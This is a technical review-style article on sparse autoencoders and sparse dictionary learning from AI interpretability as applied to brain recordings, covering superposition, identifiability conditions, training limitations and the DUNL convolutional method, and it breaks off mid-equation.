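# Sparse dictionary learning from AI interpretability applied to neural recordings

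## Sparse autoencoders and the brain data they are applied to

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that take many measurements, such as samples of a network's activity, and look for a set of patterns such that each measurement is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small artificial neural network that does this by learning to reconstruct its input through a hidden layer in which few units are active at once. SAEs became a standard tool of AI interpretability, which tries to explain what artificial networks do from the activity inside them. Since about 2025, researchers have also applied SAEs and closely related methods to recordings of brain activity.

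AI interpretability researchers can measure single artificial neurons, and neuroscientists can measure single cells or small volumes of tissue. In both fields, these units are often hard to interpret.

### Why single units are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input or of behaviour that a network represents, such as the colour red or the speed at which an animal is running. A network would be easy to interpret if every feature had its own unit. Some units come close to responding to only one feature and are called monosemantic, but many respond to several and are called polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception v1, one unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

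Living neurons can also respond to more than one feature, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that responded to pictures of both the actress and Lisa Kudrow. The two women starred in the same sitcom, so the cell arguably responded to a single feature, the sitcom. How polysemantic a unit looks depends partly on how finely the observer divides the features. Dopamine neurons are a clearer example because they respond to both the value of an event and its salience, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), an essay by the head of a Harvard group that builds sparse autoencoders for neural data.

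The leading explanation for artificial networks is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions in its activity space. That space has one axis per unit, so a direction in it is a fixed ratio of activity across the units. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare, and a threshold can filter out much of what remains.

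Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. They varied how often each feature was present. With dense features, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. They said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

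However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic units if they are rotated away from the units' axes. Bricken and colleagues consider one on/off neuron in a model that must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one token and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

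If the recorded neurons carry no more features than there are neurons, an older method such as independent component analysis (ICA) could in principle separate the features. ICA in its usual form returns at most as many components as there are measured channels. A dictionary with more patterns than channels is justified only if the features outnumber the channels.

### The autoencoder and its variants

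Write one sample of activity as a vector **x** with one number per unit. Sparse dictionary learning assumes that

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a dictionary pattern, each $f_i$ says how strongly that pattern is present, and nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The dictionary is overcomplete if it holds more patterns than **x** has numbers. Infinitely many combinations then fit any given sample, and only the demand for few active patterns narrows them down. Finding the sparsest exact combination is a problem with no known efficient general solution, and classical algorithms approximate it by a search for each sample. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single learned layer. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

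$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a baseline, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the function ReLU). Each entry of **f** is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder that may correspond to a feature. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the sample by adding up dictionary patterns, the columns of $W_d$. The third line is the loss that training minimises, averaged over samples. It is the squared reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $W_d$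 must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and scaling up the patterns to compensate.

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of input dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256, or up to 131,072 latents. A common problem during training is dead latents, which stop activating on any input.

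The L1 penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with the TopK variant, whose encoder keeps the *k* largest latents for each sample and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error and, in practice, a small term that revives dead latents. The researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of tuning λ. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the rule so that *k* holds only on average over a batch, which lets a complicated sample use more latents than a simple one.

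The Matryoshka variant addresses a different fault. A sparsity rule rewards an autoencoder for covering a sample with one specialised latent instead of a general one and a specific one together. As the dictionary grows, a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas and full stops, or a latent for female names may fire on every such name except "Lily", which has its own latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and train the first $m_1$ of them to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors. Early latents must therefore stay general, while later ones can specialise. Reconstruction is slightly worse as a result.

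### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose an experimenter records two neurons while presenting an animal with a tone, a light or a puff of air, one at a time. The tone drives only the first neuron, so the tone's direction is (1, 0). The light drives only the second, so its direction is (0, 1). The air puff drives both, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Both neurons are polysemantic, and there are three features in two dimensions.

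Now the recording is (3, 4). An air puff of strength 5 reconstructs it exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). So do a tone of strength 3 and a light of strength 4 together. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the L1 penalty is 5λ for the puff and 7λ for the pair, so the puff has the lower loss.

An encoder can find this answer by scoring each pattern against the recording, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. The tone scores 3, the light 4 and the puff 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A TopK encoder with *k* = 1 keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4). A plain ReLU encoder with the same weights would keep all three scores, and this interference would make the decoder return (6, 8), double the correct values. An encoder bias of −4 would reduce the tone and light scores to zero, but it would also cut the puff from 5 to 1. Training can reduce the interference by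 giving the encoder different weights from the decoder. Bricken and colleagues report that this happened in their autoencoders, so that latents with similar patterns interfered less with each other.

The method can give the wrong answer. If a tone and a light really did occur together, at strengths 3 and 4, the recording would again be (3, 4), and the autoencoder would wrongly identify a puff of air. The features can be recovered uniquely only if the patterns and the number of features active at once meet certain conditions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They store red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. Allowing at most two primaries at a time removes the ambiguity, but then the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

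### What brain recordings measure

Unlike any brain recording, **x** for a language model is a complete and practically noiseless list of the activity in a layer, and it is the same each time the model is given the same text.

Calcium imaging films neurons through a microscope. The neurons carry an indicator protein, such as GCaMP6f, that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell. This happens when the cell fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse with which neurons signal. The data are one brightness trace per neuron, for hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but its glow lasts some hundreds of milliseconds, so several spikes in quick succession merge into one bump in the trace. Noise comes from the small number of photons, movement of the brain and the glow of neighbouring tissue.

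Fibre photometry uses similar indicators without the microscope. An optical fibre in the brain collects light from all the labelled cells or nerve endings near its tip and produces a single trace. This trace is just as slow, and it also drifts as the indicator bleaches. Because it has only one value at each moment, it can't be decomposed across units, so researchers have to look for patterns in time instead. Ba's group uses a convolutional autoencoder that represents a trace as a few stereotyped responses, each with its own onset and size.

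Electrophysiology measures voltage with electrodes, typically tens of thousands of times a second, which is fast enough to detect individual spikes. Sorting software assigns each spike to a neuron, producing a list of spike times per neuron. Researchers usually convert these lists into spike counts in time bins ranging from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. The counts vary considerably between repetitions of the same stimulus, and the software makes sorting errors. If it merges two cells into one, the resulting "neuron" is polysemantic only because of the error.

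Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the least direct of the four. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of about five seconds, in small volumes called voxels. A voxel two millimetres on a side pools the signal of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it inevitably mixes signals, even without superposition in the neurons. For example, a voxel that covers one group of cells that responds to faces and another that responds to places will respond to both. The scanner takes an image every second or two, and head motion, breathing and heartbeat add noise, so researchers usually reduce the series of images to one estimated response per voxel and stimulus.

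The recordings are also small. The brain rows below give rounded values for ordinary experiments.

| Source of data | One sample | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | brightness of each neuron in one frame | about 108,000 in an hour at 30 frames a second |
| Fibre photometry | the trace in a window around one event | hundreds to a few thousand events per animal |
| Electrophysiology | spike count of each neuron in a 50-millisecond bin | 72,000 in an hour |
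| fMRI | response of each voxel to one stimulus | hundreds, up to some 30,000 in the largest studies, per person |
| Language model, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* | activations for one token (a word or part of one) | 1 billion |
| Language model, Bricken and colleagues | activations for one token | just over 8 billion |
| Language model, Gao and colleagues | activations for one token | 40 billion |

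An hour of calcium imaging has about 75,000 times fewer samples than Bricken and colleagues used. This ratio overstates the disadvantage, because brain dictionaries are also much smaller. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. A dictionary for 200 neurons with an expansion factor of 4 has 800 latents, so an hour of imaging provides 135 frames per latent, roughly one-twentieth of what Gao and colleagues had.

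Other differences make sparse autoencoders harder to apply to neural recordings. Bricken and colleagues shuffled together tokens from many different texts without repeating any, and found the lack of repetition important for good results. In a calcium recording, successive frames are nearly identical, and experimenters repeat stimuli on purpose. An autoencoder probably cannot learn rare features from such data at all. The latents that Bricken and colleagues found typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, and a feature that appears in one sample out of 100,000 would occur about once in the hour-long recording. Gao and colleagues also observe that unstructured noise is much harder for an autoencoder to model than structured activity, so enlarging the dictionary hardly reduces the error that noise causes.

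Pooling animals would increase the number of samples, but the microscope captures only a small part of the tissue, and different neurons in each animal, so the entries of **x** do not correspond from one mouse to the next. Language models do not have this problem. One workaround is to train a model that translates every animal's recording into a common space, and then decompose the model.

### From visual cortex to language models and back

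Sparse coding began as a theory about the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a sparse dictionary to patches of natural photographs. The learned patterns were small oriented edges, much like the stimuli that drive cells in the primary visual cortex, which suggested that the visual system encodes images sparsely. Consistent with this, *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) bases the approach on the observation that most neurons in sensory areas are relatively inactive at any moment.

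In 1996 the data were images, and the dictionary's coefficients stood for neurons. When a sparse autoencoder is applied to a brain recording, the neurons' activity is the data, and the latents stand for features that no single recorded neuron has to encode. If the visual cortex has more neurons than its input has dimensions and uses them sparsely, as sparse coding theory proposes, its single neurons should already be fairly selective, and a sparse autoencoder would have fewer mixed signals to separate.

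Sparse coding was applied to language earlier than is often reported. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace attempts to extract readable concepts from word representations back to 1989, and they list a sparse autoencoder for word vectors from 2017 and sparse coding of the language model BERT from 2021. In 2023 the scale of the work and the attention it received changed. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently showed that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from language models. The manuscript of the latter paper was already circulating in 2023.

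Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presents the work as building on earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and the full paper acknowledges Olshausen for his comments. Bricken, the paper's first author, later reprinted it as the last chapter of a Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). An earlier chapter shows that networks trained on noisy images develop sparse activity and edge-like receptive fields without any sparsity penalty.

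The recent brain studies are only partly a reverse transfer from AI to neuroscience, because the core idea had been in neuroscience from the start. Ba says that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models after his group's work on them. The group's main paper on neural data appeared in *Neuron* in March 2025, well after the language-model papers, so his claim has to rest on the several years of research before it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) dates the first use of sparse autoencoders in neuroscience even earlier, to more than two decades ago. The AI work did contribute newer variants such as TopK and Matryoshka, much larger dictionaries, and ways of testing a latent by switching it off and observing what changes.

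### Three designs

Studies that combine sparse dictionaries with brain recordings differ in the autoencoder's input, and what a result means depends on that input.

In direct decomposition, the input is the recording itself (fluorescence, spike counts or voxel responses), so the dictionary patterns are patterns of measured brain activity. Ba's decomposition of dopamine responses into value and salience is an example. The latents are computed from the data without another model in between, but noise, small samples and the mixing of signals in the measurement affect the autoencoder directly.

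To decompose a model trained on recordings, researchers first train a larger network on brain data, usually to predict a stimulus or a behaviour, and then run the autoencoder on that network's internal activity. Freeman and colleagues did this with POYO+, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on calcium imaging from 256 mice. Some of their latents responded to the orientation of a moving grating, and others to the genetic type of the recorded cells. These latents are primarily features of POYO+. They show that the recordings contained this information and that the model learned to represent it, but the mouse's brain may organise it quite differently.

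When researchers use an artificial network's features to predict brain responses, they apply the autoencoder to the network's activity, not to brain recordings. They run a language or vision model on the sentences or pictures that a person saw in the scanner, decompose the model's activity into latents, and use the latents as predictors in an encoding model, a regression from properties of the stimulus to brain responses. Klindt and colleagues describe a precursor from 2012, in which Brian Murphy and colleagues turned word vectors into sparse codes and predicted fMRI signals from them. The sparse codes predicted the signals about as well as dense vectors did and were far easier for people to interpret, with precision on an interpretability test rising from 46% to 92%. A good prediction in this design shows that brain responses vary with the same properties of the stimulus as the latents do,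 but not that the brain holds those properties as separate features, since a dense vector with the same information can predict equally well.

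## When a sparse decomposition can recover the true features

A sparse code and a dense vector can predict brain responses equally well because they may hold the same information in different coordinates. Reconstruction leaves the same ambiguity. If a dictionary *D* with strengths **f** reproduces a recording, then so does a rotated dictionary with counter-rotated strengths, for any rotation *R*:

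$$D\mathbf{f} = (DR^{-1})(R\mathbf{f})$$

Without further assumptions, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the same activity equally well, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that a dictionary holds the true features. Features are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely, up to their order and scale. Sparse dictionary learning tries to make them identifiable by assuming that few are active at once.

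### Sparsity and the rotation problem

Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane and only the first is present, with strength 1. The sample is (1, 0), and its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, is 1. If the axes turn clockwise by 45 degrees, the same sample has coordinates of about (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, so a criterion based on length can't distinguish the two sets of axes. But its L1 norm rises to √2, or about 1.41. For this sample, an L1 penalty is lowest on the true axes.

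The L1 penalty recovers the true axes only if the features usually occur separately. A sample containing both features at strength 1 has coordinates (1, 1) and an L1 norm of 2 on the true axes, but coordinates (0, √2) and a norm of √2 on the rotated axes. If a share *p* of samples cont ​ain both features and the rest contain one, the average norm is 1 + *p* on the true axes and √2 on the rotated ones. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the wrong axes when the features occur together in more than about 41% of samples.

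This calculation allows negative strengths, as classical sparse coding does. A sample with only the second feature has the rotated coordinates (−0.71, 0.71), which a sparse autoencoder could not produce because its latents are never negative. Non-negativity alone therefore rules out some wrong rotations.

### From activity to features in three steps

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) divide the recovery of features into three steps in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, the journal version of their 2025 manuscript. The first step is to show that a network's activity is a linear mixture of features, the second is to undo the mixture by sparse coding, and the third is to test whether people can interpret the result.

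The first step is surprising because the process that turns features into an image and the network that turns the image into activity are both nonlinear, yet their combination can be linear. Klindt and colleagues added an image network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activity for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the similarity clearly exceeded a baseline in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels. They explain this with a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues (2024) that a network that classifies its inputs with the lowest possible loss must represent the underlying features linearly.

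The theorem requires as many units as features, so it does not cover superposition. It also assumes features spread over the surface of a sphere, whereas sparse coding assumes that most features are zero. Even where the theorem holds, the mixture is arbitrary, and the rotation problem remains.

The second step relies on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Suppose a network has *M* units and *N* features, of which at most *K* are active in any sample. Recovery is possible with high probability if

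$$M > O\big(K\log(N/K)\big) .$$

The *O* stands for an unspecified constant factor. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, 1,000 features with 10 active at once require 10 × ln 100, or about 46 units. With 100 active, the requirement is 100 × ln 10, or about 230. If the constant were 4, the requirements would be 184 and 921, and 921 is hardly better than the 1,000 units needed to give each feature its own. The number of active features matters much more than the total, since raising the total from 1,000 to 10,000 with 10 active increases the requirement only from 46 to 69.

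The bound applies when the feature directions are already known, which is unrealistic for a brain or a language model. Sparse coding has to learn them from the data, usually by alternating between finding sparse strengths with the directions held fixed and improving the directions with the strengths held fixed. This can end in a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

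The directions must also be different enough from each other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives low mutual coherence as one condition for recovering strengths from noisy data. Mutual coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier two-neuron example, it was 0.8, the overlap between the light at (0, 1) and the air puff at (0.6, 0.8). According to the same paper, it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoder dictionaries meet such conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable even if their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. Its conditions include a limit on the number of features per sample and at least as many samples as features.

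The third step is necessary because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier for people to interpret than any mixture of features, so that interpretability can stand in for correctness. In one test of interpretability, people try to spot the intruder in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues cite Faruqui and colleagues (2015), whose annotators succeeded 57% of the time on lists from ordinary word vectors and 71% on lists from sparse codes. However, the answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. The assumption is also harder to defend for animal brains, because a true feature of a mouse's motor cortex need not mean anything to a person.

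### When single neurons already are the features

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the first step to sparse features, for classification networks that reach the lowest possible loss. It assumes that the inputs preserve all information about the features and that the logarithm of each label's probability depends linearly on the features, up to a shared constant. The part of the network's activity that affects the classification is then a linear function of the features if the network has at least as many units as there are independent combinations of features that matter for the labels. With fewer units, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and no linear decomposition can recover the features exactly.

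Zhou and Klindt then give two sets of conditions under which individual features, and not just mixtures of them, can be recovered. In the first, each class of input produces its own distribution of features. Within a class, the features are non-negative and independent, and follow exponential distributions, with many small values and a few large ones. Every class must be equally common, and the features must be equally unpredictable within each. The network must have exactly as many neurons as features, and their activity cannot be negative. The variance of the activity within classes is fixed, and among equally accurate solutions the network uses the one with the least energy (average squared activity). They prove that each neuron then encodes exactly one feature.

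An example with two independent features, each with a mean and variance of 1, shows why. A neuron that encodes one of them has an energy (average squared activity) of 2, the variance plus the squared mean. A neuron that adds both, scaled back to a variance of 1, has a mean of √2 and an energy of 3. Mixing raises the energy because the means add while the fluctuations partly cancel. If the neuron could subtract one feature from the other, with the same scaling, its mean would be 0 and its energy only 1, so the proof depends on non-negative activity.

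Biological neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and spikes use energy. Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as a possible explanation for highly selective cells such as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". If a brain area met all the conditions, its neurons would already be the features, and a sparse autoencoder would be unnecessary. In their simulations, neurons stayed aligned with the features when the features were moderately non-exponential or moderately dependent on each other, but the alignment became much worse when features could be negative.

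The second set of conditions allows superposition. The labels depend on a compressed measurement of sparse features, as when a person labels a picture after an imperfect look at it. At most *K* features are active at once, and the measurement's spark must exceed 2*K*. The spark is the smallest number of feature directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero under some set of nonzero weights. Under these conditions, a sparse search can in principle recover every feature from the network's activity.

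In the example with two neurons, any three directions in the plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. This is greater than 2*K* only if one feature is active at a time, which is why the recording (3, 4) could come either from an air puff alone or from a tone and a light together. With *M* units the spark can be at most *M* + 1, so the spark condition requires at least 2*K* units, whatever the constant in the compressed-sensing bound.

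Even in simulations that met the conditions, dictionary learning only partly recovered the true features when it was not given them. The learned features had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when one feature was active at a time, and clearly less when more were active. A solver that was given the true features during training recovered them almost perfectly.

Zhou and Klindt also tested a prediction of the theory on brain data. If two systems have recovered the same features, an easily interpretable unit in one should have a close match in the other. This held for all twelve comparisons between vision models. The brain data came from two macaques that saw the same 3,200 images, with 58 and 110 neurons recorded in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.16 and 0.14. Neither was statistically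 significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31), so the evidence from brains is weak.

### What trained autoencoders achieve

Compressed sensing guarantees that a thorough search can find the right feature strengths, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder estimates them in one step, without searching. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation over all samples by learning one formula for them.

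O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the amortisation gap is never zero if there are fewer units (*M*) than features (*N*) and two or more features can be active together. Their proof uses *N* samples, each containing a different single feature. For each sample, the encoder must give the correct score to that feature's latent and a score of zero or less to every other latent, because the ReLU sets negative scores to zero. But when two features occur together, their scores add up, and a negative score from one would make the other's latent too small. The unwanted scores must therefore all be exactly zero. The *N* samples then have linearly independent rows of scores, but an encoder that works from *M* numbers can produce at most *M* independent rows.

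The proof concerns exact recovery of every possible combination, so it does not rule out encoders that are right most of the time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder fully recovers the features in the limit where they are so rare that practically every sample contains at most one, if the autoencoder has enough latents and the feature directions have no positive overlap.

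O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each sample, with a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample. With 1,024 training samples, sparse coding's correlation with the true feature strengths was more than 10% higher than the autoencoder's. On the language model GPT-2, however, sparse coding and an ordinary sparse autoencoder both had median interpretability scores of about 0.6, while an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low score to poor tuning.

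Overlapping directions make the one-step encoder's task harder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) finds that one-step encoders favour dictionaries of nearly perpendicular patterns. The paper's alternative picks the single pattern that best matches the sample, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. For the recording (3, 4), it selects the air puff and subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving zero. This avoids the interference that doubled the plain ReLU encoder's reconstruction. On images of handwritten digits, the method reconstructed better than one-step encoders at the same sparsity. The patterns in its dictionary overlapped more, but those it combined for any one image overlapped less.

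An imperfect encoder can also prevent training from finding the right dictionary. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda to map when an autoencoder recovers features and when it merges them. The synthetic data contained 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Between four and eight features were active on average, depending on how many could occur only with a "parent" feature. With a constant of 1, the compressed-sensing bound requires about 28 dimensions for eight active features, so 64 would be ample, but with a constant above 2.3, 64 would be too few for recovery.

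Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on 262,144 noise-free samples each. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged two features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest dictionary pattern was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and the criterion was 0.95. The latents were active 10 to 28 times too often. Reconstruction error fell within a few thousand updates, after which the patterns turned only slowly and incompletely towards the true directions. The L1 penalty had failed to resolve the rotation problem. Doubling the training time raised the similarity in the best 256-latent setting from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained in the more usual way on small random batches, also failed to recover the full dictionary, although 1,100 of them could not have succeeded because they had only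 128 latents.

These experiments used the plain L1 autoencoder and a single random set of feature directions, so other variants may do better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several variants on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders, the last of which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, explained about 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all the directions, but in only one of the two kinds of data. Some combinations of method and data therefore allow recovery, but the reconstruction error does not show which. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect training may also explain why different models do not always yield the same latents.

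### Where brain recordings depart from the theory

In the compressed-sensing bound, *M* is the number of recorded neurons, but *K* is the number of all features active in the tissue, including the animal's posture and arousal as well as the stimulus. With 1,000 features and a constant of 1, 200 recorded neurons would be enough for 10 active features but too few for 100.

Recording only some neurons can also make different features look the same. If the experimenter in the two-neuron example records only the first neuron, the light disappears from the data, and the tone and the air puff differ only in strength. How much is lost depends on how the brain encodes features. If each feature involves many neurons, a large enough sample of neurons contains part of every feature. But if each neuron encodes one feature, as in Zhou and Klindt's first theorem, no decomposition can recover the features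 of unrecorded neurons, because they are absent from the data.

Exact recovery also requires noise-free activity. Suppose the numbers in the two-neuron example are spike counts, and an air puff produces 3 and 4 spikes on average. If the counts are Poisson-distributed, a common model of spiking, their standard deviations are about 1.7 and 2. A single trial could easily give (5, 2). The tone's score is 5 and the puff's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so an encoder that keeps only the largest latent would misclassify the puff as a tone. Averaging four repetitions halves the noise but leaves a quarter as many samples.

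Neural recordings provide few samples per latent. An hour of calcium imaging gives about 135 frames per latent, and the frames are not independent. In the largest fMRI studies, a dictionary of 1,000 latents would have about 30 images per latent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires at least one sample per feature, but that is only a minimum. Plascencia's autoencoders failed even with 1,024 independent, noise-free samples per feature.

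Small recordings make it more practical to run an iterative search for each sample. One-step encoders suit language models because there are so many tokens. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 406 million. A 100-step search for each of the 108,000 frames in an hour of imaging takes about 11 million steps, while a one-step encoder takes 406 million to pass through those tokens once. Researchers who decompose recordings directly could therefore avoid most of the amortisation gap, although this would not help with noise or missing neurons.

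In calcium imaging, the slow indicator makes the recorded activity less sparse than the underlying brain activity. If 10 new features become active every 100 milliseconds and the indicator glows for 500 milliseconds, each frame contains traces of about 50 features. For 1,000 features, the bound rises from 46 neurons to about 150. Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating the spikes first, but errors in that estimate enter the decomposition.

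Fibre photometry has only one channel, so *M* is the number of time points in the trace. Neighbouring points of a slow signal are nearly redundant, so there are fewer effective measurements than points. A response shifted by one point overlaps almost completely with the original, so a dictionary that allows for every possible onset has a mutual coherence close to 1.

Pooling neurons into voxels does not by itself break linearity, because a sum of linear mixtures is still a linear mixture, but it removes differences between features. If faces drive one half of the cells in every voxel and places drive the other half equally strongly, the two features produce the same pattern across voxels, and no method can separate them. Features are distinguishable in fMRI only if the cells they drive are distributed differently over the tissue. Nearby voxels also tend to respond similarly, so there are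 far fewer independent measurements than voxels. The argument from non-negative activity does not apply to voxels, because their responses can fall below the baseline.

The remaining assumptions concern the brain and would matter even in a perfect recording. The theorems on linear features apply to networks that have minimised a classification loss, and there is no such proof for a brain. Some features do not fit on a straight line. The direction an animal faces is circular, and Klindt and colleagues mention object pose as another feature with curved geometry. A sparse autoencoder can cover a circle only with several latents that each respond to one part of it, and a researcher could mistake these for separate features. Other features multiply instead of adding, for example when attention strengthens the response to a stimulus. Adding features also loses information about which properties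 belong together. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square.

Finally, some features that a brain represents are not sparse. Klindt and colleagues note that codes spread over whole populations of neurons are common in motor control and rarer in visual areas. Arousal has some value in every frame of a recording, and so does running speed while the animal is moving. If two such features are both present with strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ with separate latents and √2λ with one latent for the combination. The autoencoder can therefore merge them to lower its loss without increasing reconstruction error.

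## Splitting the activity of single neurons into events

A reward, a whiff of odour or a touch on a whisker is brief, unlike arousal or running speed, and a neuron's response to it usually fades within seconds. Events can therefore be sparse in time even when features are not sparse across a population. DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), the convolutional autoencoder from Ba's group, relies on this sparsity in time to decompose the activity of single neurons. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (2024), and later in *Neuron* (2025).

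### Short responses at sparse times

DUNL models a neuron's mean activity during a trial as a baseline plus copies of a few short response shapes, called kernels. Each copy starts at an event and has its own strength. For neuron *n* in trial *j*, with *K* kernels,

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{n,j} = g\Big(a_{n,j} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{h}_k * \mathbf{x}_{n,j,k}\Big) .$$

Here $a_{n,j}$ is the baseline and $\mathbf{h}_k$ is a kernel, which can be shared by all neurons or specific to each one. The code $\mathbf{x}_{n,j,k}$ has one entry per time step, and nearly all entries are zero. A nonzero entry marks the start of an event, and its value is the strength of the response. The asterisk stands for convolution, which places a scaled copy of the kernel at the start of each event and adds the copies where they overlap. In sparse autoencoder terms, each entry of the code is a latent, and its dictionary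 pattern is the kernel starting at that time step.

Suppose a kernel lasts two time steps and has the shape (0.8, 0.6). An event of strength 5 at the second step contributes 4 and then 3, and an event of strength 10 at the third step contributes 8 and then 6. With a baseline of zero, the trace is 0, 4, 11, 6, 0, which has a single peak even though there were two events.

The function *g* and the noise model depend on the type of recording:

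- For calcium signals, *g* leaves its input unchanged, and the noise is Gaussian.
- For spike counts, one option is a Poisson distribution with *g* as the exponential function, which keeps the expected count positive.
- The other option for spike counts is a binomial distribution. A bin of 25 milliseconds has 25 one-millisecond slots, each of which holds a spike with probability μ, and *g* is the sigmoid function, which keeps μ between 0 and 1.

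In the Poisson version, overlapping responses multiply. If two events would each double the firing rate at some moment, together they quadruple it.

Training looks for the kernels and codes that minimise

$$-\sum_j \log p(\mathbf{y}_{n,j}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_{n,j}) + \lambda\sum_{j,k}\|\mathbf{x}_{n,j,k}\|_1 ,$$

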